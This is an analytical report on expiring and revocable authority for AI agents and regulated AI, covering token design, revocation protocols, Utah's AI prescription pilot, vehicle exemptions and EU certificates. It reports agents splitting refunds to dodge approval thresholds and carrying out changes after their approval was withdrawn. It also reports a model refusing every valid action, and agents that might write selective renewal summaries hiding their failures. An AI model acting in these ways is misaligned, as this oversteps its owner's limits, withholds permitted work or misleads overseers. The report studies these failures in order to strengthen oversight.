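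The rule for sub-agents has to limit when a token ends as well as how long it lasts. An agent might get a one-hour token at 9:00 and give its sub-agent a one-hour token at 9:50. The second token satisfies τ_child ≤ τ_parent, because Tallam defines a lifetime as a length of time, but it runs until 10:50. In Tallam's design the sub-agent still loses its authority at 10:00, because every check covers the whole chain. But a payment company that checked only the sub-agent's own token would keep paying until 10:50. AgentCap avoids this problem by comparing expiry times directly.

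Sub-agents should also draw on one shared budget. If the agent gave each of five sub-agents its full budget of 20 refunds, none would exceed that limit, but together they could make 100.

The owner also needs a budget for the whole 30 days. Each task token allows at most $1,000 in refunds, which is a good limit on what a thief can do with a stolen token. But an agent working around the clock could obtain 720 tokens from a single decision by the owner. If a fraudster's messages kept misleading the agent, the firm could lose $720,000 before the grant lapsed. Limiting the grant to 300 refunds would reduce that to $15,000.

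An agent can also get around a limit by splitting one action into several smaller ones. Tallam gives the example of a support agent that needs approval for a large refund and instead issues several small credits, each below the threshold. The remedy is to apply the approval requirement to money paid out in any form, rather than only to a command called "refund".

### Authority that goes stale before its end date

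A grant can stop making sense long before it expires. Surapani and colleagues call this authorization decay, and list causes such as new instructions from the user or a document that has become more sensitive. If the retailer stops accepting returns of sale goods on June 10, the refund grant remains valid for another three weeks. AgentBound would apply the new rule at the next cycle, but only if the owner had recorded it.

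Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, three products whose agents can run commands on a user's computer. In each case the product did something that the user's approval or the operator's policy didn't cover, and the developers have since fixed it. In five cases something had changed after the approval. For example, a user approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and the old approval let the new version run. An end date would shorten the time in which this could happen, but a script can change within a minute. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action, so an end date wouldn't have helped.

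An agent's own work can make an approval stale too. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents needed approval to change a support ticket, and each approval applied only to the version the approver had seen. All five models submitted two changes at once. The first change created a new version, so the approval for the second no longer applied, but LangChain carried out both.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is to check the approval, and the facts it depends on, at the moment an action takes effect. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. But a strict version also blocks some harmless work. Under the ticket rule, a change to a field the agent had never read was enough to cancel its approval.

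The owner could instead approve everything more often, but would soon be tempted to choose "always allow". To limit requests, Surapani and colleagues suggest asking the owner again only for high-risk actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. They would use narrow tokens and a log for low-risk reading.

### Permissions that end with the job

A permission can also end when the work that justified it is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that does this for agents that write software. In one example, an agent has to add a setting to one file and carry it over to a second. It starts with access to only the first file. When it needs the second, it sends a request, and a rule written beforehand allows it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws access to the second file. The agent can't end or extend its access by saying that it has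 finished or needs more time.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the work in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread the extra file, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, an attempt to write using an old permission failed under PORTICO and succeeded without it. These results mainly confirm that the withdrawal works as designed, but they also show that withdrawing a permission on time need not disrupt the task.

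PORTICO's other restrictions did make agents fail more often. On a larger set of 37 tasks, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. Santos-Grueiro attributes the failures to permissions that were too narrow, requests the rules didn't cover, excessive caution about suspicious material and the model's mistakes. When agents had no way to request extra access, they completed only 21% of the runs. Tight permissions are therefore practical only if agents can easily get temporary extra access, which a rule, rather than a person, granted in these tests.

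This approach suits work with a clear finish that software can detect. The permission to make one refund could end when the payment company confirms the payment. But most of the retailer's 360 permissions cover chores that never finish, such as answering the mail or reordering stock, so they need an end date.

### What agents do when an approval disappears

Somebody has to enforce an end date, and experiments show that the agent is a poor choice. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro had five models work through 18 tasks that each involved a lasting change on a test service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the approval's status. The service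 itself did nothing to stop them. The table shows how often they made the change anyway:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

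(Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's own safeguards refused some of the runs.)

Without a signal, the agents went ahead in about four runs out of five. In some of those runs, they could not have discovered the change. But GPT went ahead in 8 of the 14 cases where its ordinary tools could have revealed it, and Sonnet in 9. A notice almost solved the problem for the three strongest models. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models often didn't use it.

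An end date has an advantage over a withdrawal here because the agent can know the date from the start. But agents alert to stale approvals may also abandon valid work. In a narrower test, Santos-Grueiro told the models whether the conditions for an action still held. GPT took only 4 of 215 invalid actions, but it also refused all 54 valid ones, saying it needed to check again.

It is safer for the service that carries out an agent's action to check the approval. In one test, a service that checked only whether the record had changed accepted an action whose approval had expired, while a service that also checked the approval refused it. When GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and tried to publish the corrected code after losing approval, they succeeded in all 12 runs without an approval check and in none with one.

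In 11 of those 12 blocked runs, the agents then published the code to a test site under a separate approval. Their instructions told them to do this, so nothing went wrong. But when an agent with 360 permissions loses one, it may well have another that achieves much the same result, in which case the lapse changes less than the owner expects.

Developers could easily miss these failures because common agent tests don't check for them. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark and withdrew the approval just before the agent made its first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in every run. They received full marks because the benchmark checks only whether the final database is correct.

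### Queued work and finished work

Even if every service refuses expired tokens, work that began earlier can continue, as surveillance did after Section 702 lapsed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that sub-agents may keep running, a copy of a document may remain after the agent loses access to the original, and a program that never received confirmation of a payment may send it again.

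*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines how to tell whether a grant has really ended. Suppose the refund agent puts a payment in a queue. The owner then cancels the job and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees the program shut down. All three suggest the agent has stopped, but the payment is still in the queue, and another program may carry it out an hour later.

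Zhu and Wang's protocol first stops anyone from issuing new authority under the old grant. Each service that could carry out an action must then set up a barrier against work that depends on the grant, and account for everything it accepted before then. If a service can't supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting doesn't change it to a success. Zhu and Wang accept an end date as proof only if the clocks are reliable and the date also covers any authority derived from the grant.

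In tests comparing these steps, a worker attempted an action it had prepared before the cancellation. The action went through in both tests when only the job was canceled, and it also went through when new authority was stopped but no barrier was set up. With both measures in place, the service rejected the action in two tests, and in two more that involved a restart and an outdated copy of the program. These tests were among 17 cases that all turned out as predicted, but none involved outside companies. A real payment company would have to agree to set up the barrier and report on its queue.

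Stopping everything connected with a grant would be simpler, but it can interrupt legitimate work. The retailer may have one sub-agent that prints labels for both returns and new orders. If the refund grant lapses, it should stop printing labels for returns but keep printing them for orders. Zhu and Wang allow shared work to continue only after the system has explicitly moved it to another valid grant.

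Authority may also expire while an action is under way. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu regard it as unavoidable that authority will sometimes be withdrawn while in use. They recommend deciding in advance whether actions under way may finish and how to record them. For the retailer, it is probably better to complete a refund that has already left the bank than to leave the customer's account in an uncertain state.

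An end date cannot reverse what the agent has already done. Tallam suggests pairing each action with another that undoes it, such as restoring an old address after a mistaken change. Some actions, such as sending an e-mail, cannot be undone, and the design requires explicit authorization before the agent takes them. In its finance example, a person has to approve every transfer.

### Short permissions and dangerous pairs

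AgentCap can also forbid an agent to hold certain kinds of permission together, which offers a remedy for the retailer's 7,140 unreviewed pairs of permissions. A program checks every pair before the system runs. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it checked all 28 pairs and found six that the rules prohibited. Somebody still has to write the rules, but they can be written for whole groups of permissions, such as all those for reading outside messages and all those for paying money.

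Short terms also reduce the number of pairs of permissions that an agent holds at any one time. An agent with only three permissions has three pairs. But an agent that reads a stranger's message at 9:00 still has the text in its memory at 9:05, after its permission to read mail has expired. If it then gets permission to pay suppliers, the danger is the same as if it held both permissions at once.

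A check on pairs of permissions must include expired ones, because ending an agent's permission to read protects the firm less the longer the agent remembers what it read. Tallam's design keeps a history of each session and can stop an agent that has read confidential material from sending anything outside for the rest of that session. Surapani and colleagues still list limits on combined authority among the field's main unsolved problems.

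### Whether anyone reconsiders at renewal

None of these papers tests whether people reconsider a grant when it comes up for renewal. The experiments measure whether software refuses authority that has ended, how often attacks succeed and how many tasks agents complete. When an experiment includes an owner or approver, a script simulates that person.

The designs also include little detail about the owner's decision. Tallam lists how to present requests to people as an open problem. In AgentBound the owner has to decide again only when the standing delegation ends, and Kaul and colleagues don't explain what the owner would see at that point. With 30-day terms, the retailer's 360 grants would produce 12 such decisions a day.

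A company that runs agents for many customers could fill this gap with an experiment like the newspaper's. It could give a random half of new connections a 90-day end date and give the other half none. After a year, it could count how many connections remained in each group, how many of those the customers still used, and how many customers had lost one they wanted.

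## Time-limited official permission for AI in medicine, driving and regulated products

When an official permission for an AI system is about to expire, a public office has to decide whether to extend it and on what evidence. Utah has let an AI service renew prescriptions under a one-year agreement. American regulators exempt small numbers of unusual vehicles, including driverless ones, from safety standards for two or three years. The European Union puts end dates on certificates for some high-risk AI systems.

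### A year of AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah law normally prohibits unlicensed parties from authorizing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspended enforcement of that rule for 12 months for Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant. The agreement, signed in October 2025 despite being titled a draft, let the assistant renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written.

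A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label on the medicine. The software checks a prescription database for a newer version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in the patient's health. If the case fits the guidelines, the AI approves another 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the order to a pharmacy. A doctor takes over if the case is complicated or the patient asks for one. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

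Doctors were to check the AI's decisions less as experience grew. For the first 250 patients, they would review every decision before the order reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they would review every decision afterwards, and from then on a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later lengthened the first phase. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase, and the office must still approve the move.

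This is a sensible way to grant authority, because the AI has to earn its independence during the term. The retailer could do the same by having a clerk check the agent's first 250 refunds. But the original agreement set no minimum score for the things Doctronic would measure, such as how often doctors agreed with the AI.

### What the first months showed

Doctronic had to report every month on how many requests the AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It also had to supply a random sample of cases. A status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that after about three months of use, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to fool the system might exploit. The office also said it had no robust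 evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. So in roughly two of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither doctor accepted on the information it had gathered. In about nine others, the AI held back a renewal and the reviewing doctor thought it was too cautious.

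Those figures are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun its own review. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company can respond to the overly cautious decisions by tuning the system to approve more renewals. That could help patients, but regulators should watch such changes because the tuned system would not be quite the same as the one the doctors checked.

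In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, as the Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state could have ended the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it kept the pilot going and set up a working group with the board. Early steps to tighten the terms, listed in slides from the State of Utah, include outside validation of Doctronic's data and clearer terms on liability. The office has also removed two drugs from the approved list, a headache medicine containing butalbital and the heart drug flecainide.

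All of this happened in the middle of the term. By then, monthly reports and a critical licensing board had changed the grant more than its end date had. Still, officials may have found it easier to approve an untested system because they knew the permission was temporary.

### Renewing the agreement before the final report

Utah's agreement lapses unless the office extends it. The company must request an extension at least 30 days before the term ends, and the office must answer before then. Doctronic's deadline to ask was about September 24, 2026, about a month before its term ended. The company's final report, covering any harm to users, complaints and lawsuits, was due within 30 days after the end date. An official deciding on an extension would therefore have had the monthly reports and any audits, but not necessarily the final report.

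The test for an extension is also loose. *Utah Admin. Code R166-72-7* (2024) lets the office consider whether the company's participation was useful to the program, whether more time would teach the state more, whether a new AI law is coming, and anything else relevant. The company doesn't have to prove that its system is safe or that patients benefited. This is reasonable for a research program, but it favors experiments that run late. About seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in the first phase and most of the evidence on benefits was still to come, so an official could fairly conclude that another year would teach the state a lot.

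Doctronic's agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect on May 6, halfway through that agreement's term, allows two extensions for any such agreement, so a pilot can now last three years instead of two. The law also requires the office to audit participants regularly, which should give it better evidence than companies' own reports.

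A month after the end date, the office's FAQ still gave Doctronic's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and still grouped it with the other prescription pilots. The office had not announced there whether it had granted an extension. It said only that any continuation would be its own decision and not automatic. If the agreement did lapse, the ordinary rules apply to Doctronic again. Some of the authority derived from the agreement would outlast it, since a 90-day renewal approved on the last day would supply a patient until late January 2027. That is surely better than leaving the patient without blood-pressure tablets because the agreement had ended.

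### Five agreements and no limit on the total

Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. The approved drug list for Doctronic has become shorter, but the program around it has grown. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, described four pilots in early October, and the office's own list includes a fifth:

| Company | What its AI may do |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs |
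| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe treatments for the skin |
| Expect Fitness | Assess patients and guide them through physical therapy exercises |

The last two go well beyond Doctronic's original task because they involve diagnosing patients and starting treatment, so the state has set stricter conditions. Two independent doctors must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions at first, and the company can apply for lighter checks only after the doctors and the AI agree at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases. Doctronic's early results would have fallen short of that threshold based on the first doctor's opinion but passed it if the second doctor's opinion counted, so a regulator needs to define agreement before setting a threshold.

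The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes similar precautions for Legion. The company's AI may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics and must pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

Each of the five grants looks defensible on its own, and officials can extend each one on its merits. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, warns about how such approvals add up. She has seen regulators and hospitals approve one use of AI and "pretty quickly" end up with far more of it than they had envisioned. An end date on Doctronic's agreement does not prevent this if the state signs several more agreements before then.

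By November 30 each year, the office must report to a legislative committee on its findings and the agreements in place, and recommend new laws. This is Utah's one regular review of the whole program, and legislators could use it to ask how much medical work AI now does in the state and whether they want it to do more. But it is only a review, and the committee may do no more than file the report. The pilots could also lead to permanent permission, since the program exists partly to find out which laws the state should change. In that case, the legislature's vote on the change would matter more than any extension.

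### Exemptions for vehicles without a steering wheel

American vehicle standards were written for vehicles with human drivers, so a vehicle without mirrors or a steering wheel may fail them even if it drives well. Part 555 of the federal transportation regulations lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exempt such a vehicle temporarily. The usual exemption lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12-month period. Small manufacturers that would otherwise suffer serious economic hardship can get three years. For a driverless design, the maker typically has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard, and that an exemption is in the public interest.

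NHTSA first granted such an exemption to a driverless vehicle in February 2020. The agency allowed Nuro, a delivery company, to build up to 5,000 small robots over two years without mirrors or an ordinary windshield, and required it to report on how they operated. General Motors requested an exemption in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle with no steering wheel, and withdrew the request in 2024 before NHTSA had made a decision.

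In June 2025, NHTSA promised a simpler process that would take months rather than years. In August it let Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, demonstrate its purpose-built vehicles on public roads, but under a separate research and demonstration program.

To renew a Part 555 exemption, the maker has to apply and justify it again, and NHTSA can use the reports it required during the first term. But if the maker applies at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues until the agency decides, which weakens the end date. If NHTSA took two years over a renewal, as it did over the Origin, a two-year exemption would become a four-year one without the agency approving the renewal. The rule fairly protects companies from losing their business because officials are slow. Utah instead requires its office to answer before the term ends, which puts the pressure on officials.

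Also, the end date applies only to building and selling the vehicles, so a vehicle built lawfully in the last month of an exemption can stay on the road after the exemption ends. This is probably unavoidable, because few companies would build a vehicle that they might have to scrap within two years, but it means that letting an exemption lapse only stops the fleet from growing.

The cap of 2,500 vehicles doesn't limit total delegation, and Utah has no such limit either. The cap applies to each manufacturer separately, so ten companies could sell 25,000 exempt vehicles a year. It also doesn't apply to driverless cars that keep their steering wheels and mirrors. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, built its early driverless fleet from ordinary car models that already met the standards and needed no exemption. Part 555 limits unusual equipment, and people can hand more driving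 over to software without such equipment.

### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to show that their systems meet requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. In some cases an independent organization called a notified body checks the system and issues a certificate. Article 44 limits the certificate to four years for stand-alone systems, such as some that identify people by their faces, and to five years for AI in products covered by separate safety laws, such as toys and lifts. The maker can ask to extend the certificate for further terms of the same length, but each extension requires a reassessment.

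The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products. A four-year certificate issued on the first date would run until December 2031, so regulators will not learn for years whether reassessment is a real test or a formality.

At renewal, the maker must show the notified body that the system still meets the legal requirements. The act also requires makers to collect data on how their systems perform after sale, which would be the best evidence available. But Article 44 doesn't specify how much weight that data should get in the reassessment, and the company being assessed pays the notified body. The end date matters less because a substantial change to a system requires a new assessment straight away, and a notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate early if it finds that the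 system no longer complies.

Many high-risk systems will never have a certificate to renew, because the act lets makers assess most stand-alone systems themselves, including those that sort job applications or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Makers' duties continue for as long as the system is on the market, but no outside body has to approve it after four years. These are also the systems that an ordinary company is most likely to adopt one after another.

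Where a certificate exists, renewing it involves checking whether the product is sound, but not whether the buyer still needs it or has come to rely on it too much. A police force might use ten certified systems to identify people, and all ten could pass reassessment without anyone having to consider how much of the force's work they now do in total.

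## Default expiry and periodic review compared

A police force with ten certified AI systems and a retailer with 360 permissions have the same gap in their oversight. Somebody may check each grant when its date arrives, but nobody checks the sum. End dates can still hold the sum down, depending on what happens by default, who renews and what stays in force after a lapse:

| Case | If nobody acts | Who renews, and on what information | What continues after a lapse |
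|---|---|---|---|
| Texas agencies | Agency closes | Legislature, after a staff report and hearings | Up to a year of winding down; other agencies may take over the work |
| National emergencies | Emergency ends | The president who uses the powers, with a short reason | Sometimes another emergency on the same subject |
| Section 702 | Power ends | Congress, amid wider bargaining | Court orders, for up to a year |
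| Access reviews | Permission continues | A manager, from a long list | No lapse |
| Administrators' roles | Role ends within hours | An approver or the administrator alone, from a typed reason | Eligibility to ask again |
| Apps' tokens | Software renews them | A program | Access for up to an hour after the owner withdraws consent |
| Subscriptions | Company keeps charging | A standing rule | Nothing; the customer can sign up again |
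| British bank-data access | App loses access | The customer, at the app's request | Data the app has already collected |
| Catheters with a stop order | Nurse removes it | The nurse, at the bedside with a list of criteria | Nothing; a nurse can put it back |
| AI agents (AgentBound design) | Software renews short permissions until the owner's grant ends | The owner, on information the designers don't specify | Payments already in a queue |
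| Utah's AI prescriptions | Agreement ends | A state office, mainly on the company's reports | Up to 90 days of medicine |
| Exempt vehicles | Exemption ends, unless the maker applied in time | The safety agency, on the maker's reports | Vehicles already built |

End dates had the most effect where the grant ended unless someone acted and someone other than its holder decided whether to renew it, as with Texas agencies, Section 702 surveillance and catheter orders. Presidents, by contrast, renew their own emergency declarations and let very few lapse.

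Two of the cases compare expiry with review. Congress skipped nearly all of its scheduled reviews of emergencies, but hospital reminders to remove a catheter may have worked as well as stop orders. The reminders reached doctors who were already treating the patients, whereas most legislators had little reason to look at an old emergency. Expiry therefore has the largest advantage over review where people would otherwise pay no attention.

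### How many grants stay in force

Suppose a principal makes *g* grants a month, each comes up for a decision every *T* months, and a share *x* of them ends each time. If *N* grants are in force, about *N*/*T* reach their date each month, and *Nx*/*T* of them end. The total stops growing when endings match new grants, which gives

*N* = *gT*/*x*

This formula is the same for expiry and review, so the dispute between them is about *x*. Let *a* be the share of grants that the principal really examines and *s* the share of those that the principal then ends:

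- Under periodic review, *x* = *as*.
- Under expiry, *x* = *as* + (1 − *a*) if unexamined grants lapse.
- Under expiry with automatic renewal, *x* = *as* again.

The retailer adds ten permissions a month. Suppose each comes up for a decision every six months, and the owner examines one in five and ends 30% of those. Under periodic review, unexamined permissions continue, so 6% end at each deadline. The agent would hold about 310 permissions after three years and 710 after ten, and the total would approach 1,000 after decades. Under default expiry, unexamined permissions lapse, so 86% end at each deadline and the total settles at about 70 within a year.

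But most of that reduction comes from useful permissions lapsing by mistake. Under default expiry, the owner renews 14 of every 100 permissions that reach their end date and deliberately ends six. The other 80 lapse unexamined. If they resemble the ones the owner examined, 24 of them were unwanted and 56 were still useful. An owner who mistakenly lost 56% of the permissions due at each deadline would probably stop using end dates by the second round.

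### Lapsed grants that come back

People will ask for many of the 56 back, because refunds stop or stock runs low. If they ask for all 56 and nothing else, only 30 of every 100 permissions end for good. The total then settles at 200, as it would if the owner had examined every permission.

Examining only some permissions and letting the rest lapse takes less attention than examining them all. With 200 permissions in force, about 33 come due each month. The owner examines about seven and answers about 19 requests to restore a lapsed one, for 26 decisions instead of 33. But the firm also has 19 interruptions a month, some of which may be costly.

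A bigger danger is that unwanted permissions come back as well. If the agent automatically files a request for everything it loses, and the owner agrees out of habit, expiry leads to the same 1,000 permissions as review. End dates may also make the owner readier to grant permissions in the first place. The table includes the 60% increase that Fagan and Bilgel's estimate for Congress would imply:

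| Arrangement | Share ending for good at each deadline | In force after three years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | 6% | 310 | 1,000 |
| Expiry, nothing restored | 86% | 70 | 70 |
| Expiry, half of the wanted lapses restored | 58% | 103 | 103 |
| Expiry, all of the wanted lapses restored | 30% | 176 | 200 |
| The same, with 60% more first grants | 30% | 282 | 320 |
| Expiry, every lapse restored | 6% | 310 | 1,000 |

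So easier first grants weaken the case for expiry here without destroying it.

The model is crude, particularly in keeping *s* constant. Permissions that have survived several honest decisions should be mostly useful, while those nobody has looked at for years probably aren't.

### Reading a request and clicking "yes"

Few principals know how much they actually examine. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider a likely underestimate because the answers were self-reported. They also cite a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its requests.

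Many of those approvals may be right, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. They also describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agents' work. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

A permission with an end date expires if nobody acts, but continues if someone clicks "yes" without reading. Suppose the retailer's owner carelessly renews three-quarters of the unexamined permissions and ignores the rest. Only 26% then end at each deadline, and the total settles at about 230 instead of 70, not counting any expired permissions that people ask to have back.

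The access review that Groll reprints shows how common careless clicks can be. If permissions had lapsed whenever managers didn't respond, about 6% would have ended at each review instead of about 1%. In the long run, that would leave a fifth as many permissions as periodic review does. The gain is far smaller than in the retailer's case because most of these managers did respond, and they nearly always chose "keep".

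The design of a renewal request affects whether an inattentive principal approves it or ignores it. If the agent stops work until somebody approves the request, a busy person will approve it without much thought. If a notice arrives a week before the end date and work continues, they can easily ignore it, and the permissions it covers will lapse, including any that are unwanted.

An organization can also measure how often its reviewers actually examine what they are asked to approve. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant deliberately flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit for human decision, and report how many the humans override. Airport screeners in the United States already face a similar test, in which fictitious weapons appear on their X-ray screens. The retailer could add five absurd permissions to a renewal list and count how many the owner approved.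 People who suspect a test look harder, so the result would somewhat overstate how carefully they usually review.

### Separate dates, one common date or a cap

Even 70 permissions make 2,415 pairs. If every permission has its own end date, about a dozen come due each month, and the owner decides whether each is useful. The owner never has to consider whether 70 is too many, or whether anyone in the firm could still do the work. Separate dates may lower the total, but nobody decides what it should be.

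If all the permissions ended on the same day, the owner would see the whole list and might notice that one entry lets the agent read strangers' mail and another lets it pay suppliers. But a long list is easy to approve carelessly, and a lapse is much harder to accept when it would close the business rather than delay one delivery, so the owner would probably click "renew all".

A milder rule would keep the separate expiry date for each permission and add one annual decision about the agent's total permissions. If the owner failed to make that decision, the agent could receive no new permissions but would keep its existing ones until their expiry dates, so its work could continue.

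A cap on the number of permissions would be stricter. Suppose the agent may hold at most 100. Under review at the rates above, only one would end each month, so the owner could add only one. To add ten, the owner would have to revoke nine more, which requires comparing permissions. Neither default requires that. But a cap also encourages broad permissions, since "manage the shop" counts as one and could replace fifty narrower ones. The limit would have to cover something harder to disguise, such as the total money the agent can move in a month.

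No published study seems to have tested common dates or caps for AI systems. In the nearest proposal, *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) would have a regulator set one error budget for each firm, which is the highest acceptable chance that testing will wrongly approve even one unreliable system. A firm with a budget of 5% and ten systems could test each at 0.5%. To add an eleventh, it would have to take some of the budget from the others and test them more strictly. A firm could still run any number of systems if it did enough testing, so the budget limits mistaken approvals rather than authority. The regulator would also have to track the whole firm, because otherwise the firm could register each system separately and claim a new budget every time.

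### When a lapse costs too much to threaten

Legislators can get concessions from an agency that is due to expire because they occasionally let one close. A retailer that has delegated refund approvals to an AI loses the option of letting that authority expire once the clerk who used to approve refunds has moved to other work and forgotten how.

Dependence can grow because an AI system works well. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that uses an automated checker to catch errors and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. In the paper's numerical example, an organization with a weaker checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. An organization with a better checker no longer pays for routine practice, and catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5%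 when it first fails. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but the logic is plausible and suggests that the systems that perform best may be the hardest to let lapse.

Retraining that begins after a grant lapses comes too late. If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to take effect, the firm must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum it can accept.

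The evidence on how quickly people lose skills is mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who never had the assistant. The second experiment corrected a flaw in how the first had excluded participants, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the drop probably reflects missed practice and reduced effort more than the loss of an established skill.

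Studies of colonoscopy are closer to the retailer's problem because the doctors were already trained. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. After their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons to doubt the result: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

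A later Norwegian trial found no decline in polyp detection. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 29.7% of examinations before and 30.0% after. The trial measured something slightly different from the Polish study and was too small to exclude a modest decline, but it makes it less likely that several months of using AI causes a large one.

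The Norwegian design also suggests that the best reply to the problem of dependence is to schedule periods without the AI while people can still manage. The retailer's clerk could handle all refunds for one week each quarter, which would keep the clerk in practice and show the firm how a lapse would affect it. In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), doing one task in ten without AI raised people's long-run ability by 37%, and doing one in five raised it by 92%. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but regulators in other fields already require such practice. Gan and Gan note that American nuclear reactor operators lose their active status unless they work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. That status is an expiring grant held by the people who would have to take over.

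*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) argues that firms will tend to give workers too little practice, because the firm pays for it but workers can take the skill to another job. Setting an early first expiry date avoids some of this expense. If the agent's refund permission runs for only three months at first, the clerk will still remember how to handle refunds when the owner decides whether to renew it.

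### Renewals that the AI writes

The owner of 360 permissions will want a summary before each renewal, and the agent is the obvious choice to write it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) calls this "chancellorization", in which people keep the right to sign while real power moves to whoever selects the information and writes the draft.

In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor of Ming China abolished the post of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself. No one person could handle the paperwork, so secretaries began to attach a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, but rejecting one meant working out another from scratch, so in practice emperors approved what the secretaries proposed.

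A drafter can have this effect without lying. Niu also describes Tang dynasty eunuchs who carried messages to the emperor and came to control the order in which he received them. If a report of famine arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign, the famine played no part in the decision. An agent's renewal report could correctly list 2,000 refunds paid on time but leave out the folder containing the complaints.

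A clean record is also weak evidence for renewing a grant, because an agent that hides its problems can produce the same report as one that solves them. Niu tested a related idea on ten rich democracies and found that as governments put more services online, the public record was less likely to contain any AI failures. The sample is small, and Niu accepts that those governments may simply have been safer.

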